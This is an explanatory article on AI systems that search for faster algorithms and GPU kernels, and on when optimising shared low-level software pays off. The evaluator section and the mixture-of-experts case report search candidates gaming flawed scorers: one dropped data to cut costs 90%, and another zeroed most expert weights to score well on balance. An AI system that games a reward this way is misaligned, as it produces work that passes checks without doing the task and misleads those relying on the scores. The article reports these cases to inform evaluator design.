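# Whether AI-discovered algorithms speed up AI progress, and when it pays to optimise shared low-level software

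## What low-level software is and how its speed is measured

Low-level software is the code that turns an AI model's mathematical operations into instructions for a chip. Most large models run on accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations in parallel, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Two programs that multiply the same matrices on the same accelerator can differ in speed by a factor of several hundred, and specialist engineers have long written the fast ones by hand. AI systems now do part of that work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. The system found a better rule for dividing up matrix multiplications, which made an important component of Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time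 by 1%.

Results like this raise the question of how much faster AI would improve if AI systems improved the code that trains and runs them. It is also not obvious when an optimisation is worth paying for or who should pay, because new chips make old code obsolete and many firms rely on the same code. The two questions are connected because a faster algorithm saves no computing time, and so does not speed up AI progress, until someone has paid to find it, check that its answers are right and build it into the software that people run.

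### From a model's code to the chip

A language model might multiply a matrix of numbers that represent the text so far by a matrix of weights it learned in training. The researcher who wrote the model asks for this product in one line of code. That line calls a framework, such as the widely used PyTorch, which provides building blocks that let people write models without thinking about the chip. Matrix multiplication is a primitive, a basic operation that a great many programs call. Sorting and attention, which is discussed below, are also primitives.

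The framework usually passes the job to a library, a collection of ready-made programs for common operations. On an NVIDIA GPU, PyTorch defaults to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear algebra library, which holds many programs for matrix multiplication. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, cuBLAS uses a heuristic to select the option predicted to perform best for the matrices' dimensions. The GPU then runs a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation. The kernel divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles, and each tile goes to a group of threads on one of the GPU's processors. NVIDIA's A100 has 108 of these processors.

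The heuristic does not always select the fastest kernel. In *Performance Issue*, a thread on PyTorch's discussion forum, a user with an A100 found that cuBLAS often ran kernels written for an older type of chip, and that kernels written for the A100's type were significantly faster when called directly.

A compiler translates the model's code into new kernels instead of looking up existing ones. PyTorch includes a compiler called TorchInductor, which generates its GPU kernels mainly through Triton, a programming language for writing kernels. A compiler can fuse several operations into one kernel, so that the chip reads the data once instead of once per operation.

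*CuTeGen* (2026), a paper on generating kernels with language models, describes the limits of each layer. NVIDIA's libraries are very fast, but they are closed-source and cover only predefined operations. CUTLASS, a set of templates for building custom kernels, requires a lot of manual engineering. Triton is easier to write but gives the programmer less control, and compilers generally apply fixed patterns of optimisation. Efficient custom kernels therefore often depend on experts, and AI-driven search tries to reduce that dependence.

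A few shared kernels account for most of a language model's running time. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) profiled transformers, the design behind today's language models. cuBLAS matrix multiplications and the attention kernel FlashAttention took 80–86% of the time when the models were producing output, and 64% in a training run. An improvement to either would reach almost everyone who runs such models, but experts have already spent more effort on these kernels than on any others.

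### Why moving data can take longer than arithmetic

An accelerator keeps most of its data in a large main memory and has a much smaller, faster memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. According to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), the A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its processors has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, and together these on-chip memories deliver around 19 terabytes per second. A kernel loads its inputs from main memory, computes, and writes its outputs back.

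Its running time therefore has two components:

- time for arithmetic = number of operations ÷ operations per second
- time for data = bytes moved ÷ bytes per second

The chip can usually do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines how long the operation takes. The operation is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if moving the data does, in which case part of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Engineers tell which case applies by comparing the operation's arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved, with the chip's ratio of arithmetic operations per second to bytes moved per second.

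*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online book from Google DeepMind (2025), gives the figures for NVIDIA's H100: about 989 trillion operations and 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or roughly 295 operations per byte. Take two square matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, stored at two bytes per number. Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes 2·M·N·K operations, here 1.1 trillion, which need at least 1.1 milliseconds. Reading both inputs and writing the output moves 0.4 gigabytes, which takes 0.12 milliseconds. The multiplication is compute-bound by a wide margin. (Real programs are somewhat slower, since H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their stated peak.)

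If the second matrix shrinks to 128 columns, as it does when a model processes only 128 tokens (pieces of text) at a time, the arithmetic falls to 17 microseconds. But the chip must still read the whole first matrix, and moving the data takes 41 microseconds, so an algorithm that halved the arithmetic would save no time.

Many operations are memory-bound on any current chip. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, at a quarter of an operation per byte. The threshold below which an operation is memory-bound rose from about 139 operations per byte on NVIDIA's V100 to about 295 on the H100, and Modal, a cloud computing company, reports a further rise with the Blackwell chips that followed. As arithmetic gets faster relative to memory, more operations become memory-bound.

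The calculation for the large matrices assumed that each number crosses from main memory only once. The kernel has to be written to achieve this, because the matrices are far too big for on-chip memory. Each entry of the output depends on a full row of one input and a full column of the other. A kernel that fetched that row and column from main memory again for each of the 67 million entries would move 2.2 terabytes and take about two thirds of a second, about 590 times as long as the arithmetic.

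Tiling reduces this traffic. The kernel computes the output one block at a time, say 128 by 128 entries, and fetches matching pieces of the rows and columns that the block needs. It uses each fetched number for 128 entries instead of one, so the traffic falls by a factor of 128, to about 17 gigabytes. A cache shared by all the chip's processors can serve many of the remaining repeat reads.

Larger tiles reuse more data, but there are fewer of them to spread over the chip. In an NVIDIA example on the A100, an output of 2,304 rows and 1,536 columns is divided into tiles of 256 by 128, which makes exactly 108 tiles, one for each processor. Widening the output by eight columns, about half a percent, raises the number of tiles to 117. The extra nine have to run in a second round, which roughly doubles the running time.

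### Attention, block by block

FlashAttention applies tiling to attention, which at first sight seems not to allow it. Attention is the step in which a transformer weighs each token of a text against the others. For a text of N tokens, it starts from three matrices, the queries Q, the keys K and the values V, each with N rows and a small number of columns, often 64 or 128. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives an N×N matrix of scores. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying the weights by V gives the output.

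The standard implementation writes the score matrix to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes out the weights and reads them back. With 8,192 tokens and two bytes per number, the score matrix takes up 134 megabytes, while Q, which has 64 columns, takes up 1 megabyte.

The softmax is hard to compute in blocks because each weight depends on the whole row. For scores x₁, x₂, … with maximum m, the weight of xᵢ is e^(xᵢ−m) ÷ ℓ, where ℓ is the sum of e^(xⱼ−m) over the row. To work in blocks, the kernel keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and rescales the sum whenever the maximum rises. Suppose a row holds the scores 1, 3, 2 and 5, and the kernel processes them two at a time. After the first pair, the maximum is 3 and the sum is e⁻² + 1 = 1.135. The second pair raises the maximum to 5, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by e^(3−5), which gives 0.154, and adds e⁻³ + 1 =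 1.050. The total is 1.203, exactly what a pass over the full row would give. The kernel rescales the partial output in the same way, and never writes the full score matrix to main memory.

Training also has a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and needs the scores again. FlashAttention recomputes them, which takes extra arithmetic. Dao and colleagues measured the effect for both passes together on an A100, using the attention of a mid-sized GPT-2 model. Arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, while traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. Running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, so comparing operation counts alone would have favoured the slower method.

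Once attention no longer stores the full score matrix, arithmetic rather than memory limits its speed. Later versions of FlashAttention speed up the arithmetic, and researchers have also used AI systems to do this. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent optimised attention for seven days on a Blackwell GPU. Its best kernels ran up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than the version in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks.

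### Speed-up and time saving

Percentages like these are easy to misread. A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, so 2× means half the time. The time saving is the share of the old running time that is no longer needed:

time saving = 1 − 1 ÷ speed-up

"23% faster" normally means a speed-up of 1.23×, which leaves 1 ÷ 1.23 = 81.3% of the old running time, a saving of 18.7%. Had the new kernel taken 23% less time, the speed-up would have been 1.30×. If a kernel uses $10 million of computing a year (an assumed figure), a speed-up of 1.23× frees $1.87 million of it, not $2.3 million.

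| Result | Speed-up | Time saving |
|---|---|---|
| AVO's attention kernel against cuDNN, best case | 1.035× | 3.4% |
| AVO's attention kernel against FlashAttention-4, best case | 1.105× | 9.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini | 1.23× | 18.7% |
| AlphaEvolve's changes to FlashAttention code, best case | 1.325× | 24.5% |
| FlashAttention against standard attention, GPT-2 | 5.7× | 82.5% |

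The speed-up in each row depends on the baseline, which is the existing implementation that the new one was timed against. *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell* (Dakkak, Liu and Wang, 2025) begins with a four-line kernel that reaches 0.3% of the speed of cuBLAS. Against that kernel, matching cuBLAS would count as a speed-up of more than 300×.

### Four kinds of gain

Reports of "faster algorithms" cover at least four different things.

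Some new algorithms need fewer arithmetic operations. The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice reduces this to 49. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The lower count holds on any chip, but whether it saves time depends on how the new method affects memory traffic and how well it suits the hardware.

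**A faster implementation of the same operation** gives the same answer, apart from rounding, but organises the work better. FlashAttention is an example, even though it does 13% more arithmetic, and so are the kernels from AVO.

A person or program can choose **better settings** for the code's adjustable parts, such as tile sizes, without changing the code itself. AlphaEvolve's rule for Gemini is one example. Its rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres is another, on a larger scale, and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

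**A more efficient training method** changes what the computer has to do to produce a model, so that the same capability takes less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives two large examples. One is the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The other is "Chinchilla" rebalancing, which changed how developers split a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. By the paper's extrapolation, the two together account for 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

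In forecasts of AI, "algorithmic progress" mostly refers to progress in the training method. A post in Gradient Updates, an opinion newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The post's writer, who does not speak for the institute, considers "algorithmic" partly a misnomer, since much of the reduction may come from better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calls one algorithm twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. It approximates compute as 6 × the number of parameters (the model's weights) × the number of training tokens, a formula that does not include running time. The paper's introduction lists FlashAttention among the improvements that have driven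 the field, but a faster kernel can affect the paper's measure only indirectly, for instance by making it practical to train on longer texts.

Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters trains on 200 billion tokens at 40% utilisation, meaning the program runs at 40% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. The formula gives 1.2 × 10²² operations, or about 8,400 hours on one H100. Better kernels that raise utilisation to 44% cut this to about 7,700 hours, but they don't change the number of operations, so they don't add to measured algorithmic progress. A training method that needs half as many operations cuts the time from 8,400 to 4,200 hours. With both changes the run takes about 3,800 hours, because the two gains multiply. Forecasts that "algorithmic progress" will continue to bring several-fold yearly gains therefore don't cover kernel improvements, and a record-breaking kernel is weak evidence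 for them.

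## Choosing the target: fewer operations or less running time

A search for faster code can aim to reduce the number of arithmetic operations or the running time on a particular chip, but reducing one can increase the other. FlashAttention does more arithmetic than standard attention but finishes in less than a fifth of the time. The opposite case, where a method does less arithmetic but may still run slower, has the longest record in matrix multiplication.

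### Strassen's seven multiplications

The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 Strassen found a method that takes seven multiplications. If the first matrix has entries a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁ and a₂₂, and the second has entries b₁₁ to b₂₂, the seven products are:

- S₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- S₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- S₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- S₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
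- S₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- S₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- S₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The top row of the answer is S₁ + S₄ − S₅ + S₇ and S₃ + S₅. The bottom row is S₂ + S₄ and S₁ − S₂ + S₃ + S₆.

Suppose the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top-left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which matches the textbook sum 1×5 + 2×7.

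The method needs 18 additions and subtractions, so on single numbers it takes 25 operations, compared with 12 for the textbook method. It becomes worthwhile when the entries are large blocks of a bigger matrix. The formulas still hold for blocks because they always multiply an a by a b in that order. Multiplying two blocks with n rows and columns takes about 2n³ operations, while adding them takes only n², so for large blocks saving one multiplication outweighs many extra additions.

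A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Applying the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each further fourfold increase in the number of rows multiplies that count by 49 instead of 64, so for N rows the count grows as N^(log₄49), or N^2.807, instead of N³.

### What the extra additions cost

Multiplying the two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices from the earlier H100 example takes 1.11 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. One level of Strassen's method splits each matrix into four 4,096-by-4,096 blocks and saves one of the eight block multiplications, or 139 microseconds. But it also requires 18 block additions. Each one reads 67 megabytes and writes 34, which takes about 30 microseconds, so together they take 541 microseconds. The whole multiplication then takes 1.51 milliseconds, 36% longer than before, even though it uses 12% fewer operations.

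A kernel can avoid much of this traffic by fusing the additions with the multiplications, so that it forms the sums as it loads the blocks. Without fusing, Strassen's method saves more time on an H100 than the additions take only when the matrices have more than roughly 32,000 rows. On the older V100, whose arithmetic is slower relative to its memory, the threshold is about 15,000 rows by the same calculation. Newer hardware has therefore made Strassen's trade of fewer multiplications for more additions less favourable.

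Strassen's method also loses precision. When the matrix with rows (1000, 1) and (1, 1) is multiplied by itself, the bottom-right entry is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. Strassen's formula computes it as 1,002,001 − 2,000 + 0 − 999,999, which is also 2 if the computer keeps every digit. A computer that keeps six significant digits rounds the first number to 1,002,000 and gets 1. The textbook method on the same computer gets 2, because it never forms the large numbers that have to cancel. The two-byte formats common in AI training keep only two or three digits, so rounding can introduce errors even in the sums that go into Strassen's seven products.

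### From 49 multiplications to 48 and 47

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searches for methods like Strassen's by playing a one-player game. The game starts from a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones that encodes which pairs of entries a correct multiplication has to combine. On each move, AlphaTensor chooses one product of the kind listed above and the places in the output where it will be used, then subtracts that product's contribution from the table. When the table contains only zeros, the chosen products add up to a correct method. AlphaTensor loses one point per move, so the method with the fewest multiplications gets the best score.

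This set-up makes correctness easy to check, but the search is hard because, for most sizes of interest, a player has more than a trillion possible moves at each step. AlphaTensor's neural network learned to identify promising moves by training on its own past games and on artificial examples with known solutions. Training took about a week.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic any term that appears twice cancels out, which allows shortcuts that fail for ordinary numbers. Neural networks use ordinary numbers, so they can't use this method. *Better Algorithms through Faster Math*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports the drop from 49 multiplications to 47 without mentioning the restriction. In ordinary arithmetic AlphaTensor matched Strassen's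 49 for 4×4 matrices and improved on the known methods for some rectangular shapes. For example, it reduced the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 multiplications to 76.

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method followed in 2025. Google DeepMind notes that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that they cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices. They rely on a×b being equal to b×a, which is not generally true when a and b are blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, so it can be applied recursively.

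| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Growth for N rows | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 64 | N³ | any |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | N^2.807 | any |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | N^2.792 | complex numbers |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | N^2.777 | modulo 2 only |

Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves 2% at each level of recursion. Six levels, enough to reduce a matrix with 4,096 rows to single numbers, would save 12%. A practical program would stop much earlier, because library kernels are already so fast on moderately sized blocks that splitting them further takes more time than it saves. With one level the saving is 2%, before accounting for any extra additions, memory traffic or lost precision.

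The 48-multiplication method also gives exact answers for real matrices, but the version Google DeepMind published uses complex numbers in its intermediate steps. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three or four real multiplications, so on the real-valued matrices of a neural network the method could need 144 or more real multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's.

### Searching on measured time

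Methods that use the same number of multiplications can also run at different speeds, so the count alone can't identify the fastest. AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 distinct ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, and they differ in the number and arrangement of their additions.

In a separate experiment, Fawzi and colleagues changed the reward to favour faster methods. When a game ended in a correct method, the system turned it into code, ran it on a chip and subtracted the running time from the reward. The test was to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each divided into 16 blocks. The code applied the method once and used the existing library to multiply the blocks. The team ran the search for two chips, NVIDIA's V100 and Google's second-generation TPU.

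On both chips, the search found methods that ran faster than applying Strassen's algorithm twice, although they used the same number of multiplications and more additions. The compiler could fuse these additions more efficiently. The gains extended to matrices larger than the one used in the search, but a method tuned for one chip did less well on the other. Counting operations would not have revealed the speedup or its dependence on the chip.

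The size of the gain depends on the baseline. According to Communications of the ACM, the tailored methods ran up to 20% faster on these chips. That comparison is with standard multiplication, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS on the GPU. Strassen's method also beat standard multiplication in these tests, and *Article Review*, a 2022 blog post, puts the improvement over Strassen at roughly 3–10%. Only that smaller gain can be credited to AI, because Strassen's method had already been available for decades.

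Most software has not used it. According to the blog post, numerical stability is a likely reason, and the same objection will probably keep AlphaTensor's methods out of use. The paper leaves stability for future work. Alhussein Fawzi, its lead author, told the magazine that the hardware result was a proof of concept and not the same as putting the algorithms into real systems.

Some early readers of the paper thought the search procedure might be worth more than the methods it had found. A developer could use it to write kernels for each sufficiently large training run, fitted to that run's matrices and chips. The gain on any one multiplication would be small, but large runs cost enough to justify writing the kernels if a machine did the engineering. These readers also cautioned that losing even one bit of precision might outweigh the gain.

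Google has since adopted part of the idea. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule speeds up the kernels used to train Gemini, but it leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, so the 48-multiplication method did not contribute to that speedup. A tiling rule is also a smaller change than a new set of kernels for every training run. The AVO agent's attention kernels are closer to custom code, but they were written for a widely used operation rather than a single run.

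### Sorting a handful of numbers

AlphaDev, another DeepMind system, targeted speed from the start. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) describes how the system built sorting programs from assembly instructions, the elementary commands that a processor carries out. AlphaDev added one instruction at a time and received rewards for programs that sorted correctly and ran quickly.

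The programs sort only three to five items. Larger sorting routines call them many times, so they run very often. They are also small enough to test thoroughly. Three different items can come in only six orders, so a test of a three-item program can cover every order.

Some of the improvements removed a single instruction, which matters in a program that has only a few. In one case, the existing code computed the minimum of three values where the surrounding steps made the minimum of two sufficient.

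Mankowitz and Michi report that the new routines made the sorting library up to 70% faster on short sequences and about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000 items. If these figures are speed-ups, they correspond to time savings of up to 41% and about 1.7%. The gain is smaller on long sequences because a long sort spends most of its time on work outside these routines. If the routines ran 1.7 times as fast throughout, a 1.7% saving would mean they took up only about 4% of a long sort's original running time.

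The team translated the programs into C++ and contributed them to libc++, the standard C++ library of the LLVM compiler project. This was the first change to that part of the sorting library in over a decade. AlphaDev also found a version of a hashing function that is 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. Hashing functions turn data into short codes for quick lookup. The new version went into Abseil, an open-source library.

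AlphaDev's percentage speedups on long inputs are smaller than those of AlphaTensor's tailored methods, but its code reached millions of developers. The new routines return the same sorted list as the old ones, so users lost no precision and did not have to rewrite their programs. However, sorting on ordinary processors is a small part of training a language model, so the direct effect on AI progress is slight.

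### The theory results of 2026

In autumn 2026 two papers settled questions that had been open for decades, one of them with an algorithm that an AI model discovered. Both papers are about how running time grows as the input gets very large, a measure that ignores constant factors, and neither is about an operation that accounts for most of the running time of language models.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes time proportional to n², and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved this with an algorithm whose running time grows as n^1.9992. The same approach finds the shortest path between every pair of points in a network of n points in time n^2.9995 instead of n³. Claude, Anthropic's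 AI model, discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in the proof checker Lean.

The algorithm is related to Strassen's. It splits a matrix product into smaller and smaller pieces but follows only the branches that lead to entries it needs. Problems such as 3SUM can be turned into matrix products in which only a small share of the entries matter, and the algorithm uses less than one operation per entry of the full product.

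For a billion numbers, the ratio of n² to n^1.9992 is n^0.0008, or 1.017, so the new algorithm would be 1.7% faster if each step took as long as before. The steps take far longer, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants "enormous" and the algorithms potentially impractical in their current form. Even if the constant were only ten times that of the textbook method, which is a generous assumption, the new algorithm would not overtake the textbook method until 10^1250 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Earlier researchers had already removed factors that grow with the logarithm of n. The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30, so in theory removing even one such factor saves far more time at that size than the new exponent does.

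The practical value of the result is that it gives people reason to look for faster algorithms for other problems. Proofs that many of these problems were hard relied on the assumption about 3SUM or its counterpart for shortest paths. Some now have faster algorithms, including one used to compare RNA structures. For others, including a version of attention whose inputs change over time, an argument that existing methods could not be beaten no longer holds. The researchers also expect that the exponents can be lowered further. They would have to fall a long way to matter in practice, because at a billion numbers even a perfect implementation with no extra constant factor would gain only 1.7%.

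In a network whose links have weights, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) proves that an algorithm can find this tree in time proportional to the number of links, without making random choices.

Earlier algorithms had left little room for improvement. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs*, an older paper on related problems, lists a linear-time algorithm that makes random choices and one that doesn't, which takes time m × α. The factor α grows very slowly, and Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that it is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. The older paper also lists an algorithm by Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran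 that was already known to be as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, although nobody knew how fast that was. The new proof implies that this existing algorithm runs in linear time, but it doesn't make a program based on the algorithm run any faster.

The constant factor, which is only part of the obstacle for 3SUM, has already fallen sharply for minimum spanning trees. According to Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, the first explicit bound after the proof was 944 comparisons per link in the worst case. Zadeh reduced it to 5.824 and showed that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than 1.641 on every large network. The common approach of sorting the links by cost takes nearly 30 comparisons per link for a billion links, so the bound of 944 was useless in practice, but 5.824 would be a real reduction. The bound leaves out the work between comparisons and the time spent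 fetching links from memory, so only a timed implementation could show whether the reduction makes a program faster.

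## Running the search

Google DeepMind traces the approach used in AlphaEvolve back to superoptimisation. The first superoptimisers, written in the 1980s, looked for a faster version of a piece of code by systematically trying alternatives. Later researchers used genetic search, random sampling and reinforcement learning instead, and language models now propose the alternatives.

The search has seven steps. People state the task, choose a starting program and build an evaluator, which checks each candidate program for correctness and measures its speed. The system then generates candidates, selects the ones to build on, repeats the process and stops.

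### AlphaEvolve's loop

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a working program and marks the parts that the system may change. Those parts can start out crude, for example as a function that always returns the same number, as long as the program runs. The user also supplies the evaluator, which returns one or more scores. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others as inspiration.
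2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background material, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which gives the lines to replace and the new lines.
4. The system applies the edit, runs the evaluator and stores the new program with its scores.

The database keeps varied programs as well as good ones, because a slow program may contain an idea that a later edit turns into a fast program. It combines two older methods, one that keeps the best program of each of several types and one that lets separate populations develop side by side.

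AlphaEvolve uses two models to propose edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and generates most of them, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally generates better ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model outputs, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. With so few candidates, a user can devote about 100 hours of computing to evaluating each one.

Google DeepMind tested the parts of this design by removing them one at a time on two mathematical tasks: finding matrix multiplication methods and packing spheres around a central sphere. In one test, the model received the original program in every round instead of building on earlier candidates. In another, the prompt contained no background material. On the matrix task, the team also tried using only a small model, limiting edits to one function, and switching off a feature that lets the model improve its own prompts. Every removal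 made the results clearly worse. Neither task involved a kernel, so the tests are only indirect evidence about searches for low-level code.

### The task and the starting program

Stating the task includes deciding what the search may change. AlphaEvolve found its 48-multiplication method by editing a program that looks for multiplication formulas by numerical optimisation, rather than by editing the formulas themselves. One improved version of that program took 15 successive changes.

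For Gemini's matrix multiplication kernel, Google DeepMind let the system change only the rule that picks tile sizes. The kernel performs the same mathematical operation whatever the rule, so a bad candidate could slow it down but not make its results wrong. This restriction also meant that the search could find better tile sizes for the existing kernel, but not a better kernel. The usual alternative to a rule is to time many tile sizes for every new matrix shape, which interrupts researchers each time a shape changes.

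The best evidence on starting programs comes from outside kernel work. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, three open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve, on ten problems in computer systems research. Each search took one to eight hours and cost at most $30, not counting the hours or days researchers spent on prompts and evaluators.

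One problem was to reorder a table so that a language model reading it row by row could reuse more of its earlier computation. The search stagnated when it started from a program that never reordered columns. When it started from the best published method, it found a program that achieved similar reuse and ran three times as fast.

A strong starting program can also hold a search back. In another problem, scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that may disappear at any moment, starting from a simple program led to better results than starting from the best published method, which kept the search close to its design. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting from three to five programs with different structures. On the table problem, this raised the best score from 0.74 to 0.7755.

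### The evaluator

A search produces whatever its evaluator rewards, so the test inputs should resemble real use. For the tiling rule, Google DeepMind collected matrix shapes from people who were using the kernel. The search timed candidates on half of the shapes, and the team kept the other half to check that the winning rule also worked on new shapes. Running quick tests first saves computing time, because many faulty candidates fail before they reach the slower ones.

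Designers disagree about how to score incorrect programs. NVIDIA's AVO gives them zero, so speed cannot make up for a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues prefer a low score to a zero, because a broken program may contain a good idea. On the table problem, one candidate hit a 600-second time limit, but after a repair it took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of its run. A zero matters less in AVO, where the agent can repair its failed attempts before it submits anything.

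The evaluator can also return more than a score, but extra detail does not always help. On the job-scheduling problem, searches given only the overall cost found programs that reduced it by 7.7%. The reduction was 13.0% with details of the five worst cases, but only 10.2% with a breakdown of every case, probably because the programs overfitted to the test cases.

A flawed evaluator can give a high score to a program that doesn't do its task. One of the ten problems was to find cheap routes for copying data between clouds. When the system could rewrite the whole file, one candidate cut costs by 90% because it left out some of the data. Restricting edits to marked sections prevents many such shortcuts but also rules out some useful redesigns.

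### A worked case: balancing experts across GPUs

The largest speed-up that Cheng and colleagues report is for a load-balancing algorithm used in running mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so if one GPU holds the most popular experts, the others have to wait for it. The algorithm copies popular experts and spreads them across the GPUs, and it has to run again whenever demand shifts. The task was to make it faster without making the load less even.

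The starting program came from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It goes through the experts from busiest to least busy and places each on the GPU with the lightest load so far. This takes 693 milliseconds, mostly because it loops through the experts in Python, which runs loops slowly. The team also had a private program from a leading AI lab that achieved the same balance in 19.5 milliseconds.

The evaluator was a 168-line simulator that replayed shifting loads. Its score gave equal weight to how evenly the algorithm spread the load and how fast it ran. The evaluator initially allowed one candidate to achieve an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight, so the team then required at least one copy of every expert.

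The best program, which ShinkaEvolve found, assigns experts to GPUs in a zigzag. Suppose eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and there are four GPUs. The first four experts go to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the next four go to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1, so every GPU gets a load of 9. Assigning both rounds in the same direction would give loads of 12, 10, 8 and 6. DeepSeek's method also produces four loads of 9 here, but it must compare the GPUs again before placing each expert. In the zigzag, an expert's rank alone determines its GPU, so the program can place all the experts at once.

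The new program runs in 1.51 milliseconds, about 13 times as fast as the private program and about 460 times as fast as DeepSeek's. The 13-fold figure is the fairer measure of progress because the private program was the best existing one. An earlier paper from the group, *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported a 5× speed-up on this problem.

The 13× result was also exceptional. Averaged over three runs, ShinkaEvolve's programs scored 0.118 with one language model and 0.120 with another, slightly below the best human program's 0.127. A single run might have found no improvement. Human hints can help when a run gets stuck. One search on this problem stopped improving after 12 rounds, and a suggestion to allocate copies in proportion to demand then raised its score by 28%. But on a different problem, hints led the search to worse designs. Cheng and colleagues therefore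 advise starting without hints and adding them only when progress stops.

### What the rounds go to

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined the programs that such systems generate during a search. The study recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four systems on 16 tasks from mathematics and competitive programming. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings, although edits that changed a program's structure or made it more efficient were more likely to raise its score.

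The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it. Some of this waste is unavoidable, since nobody knows in advance which branch will succeed. But about 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run, which suggests that the systems make poor use of what they have already tried.

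### AVO: an agent in place of the loop

In AlphaEvolve, fixed code controls which earlier programs the model sees and when its edits are tested. AVO, which NVIDIA published in March 2026, gives this control to a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands over a long session. Chen and colleagues gave the agent the evaluator, all earlier versions of the kernel and reference material that included chip manuals and FlashAttention-4's source code. The agent can read, edit, test and debug in any order. It saves a new version only if that version is correct and scores at least as well as the best so far.

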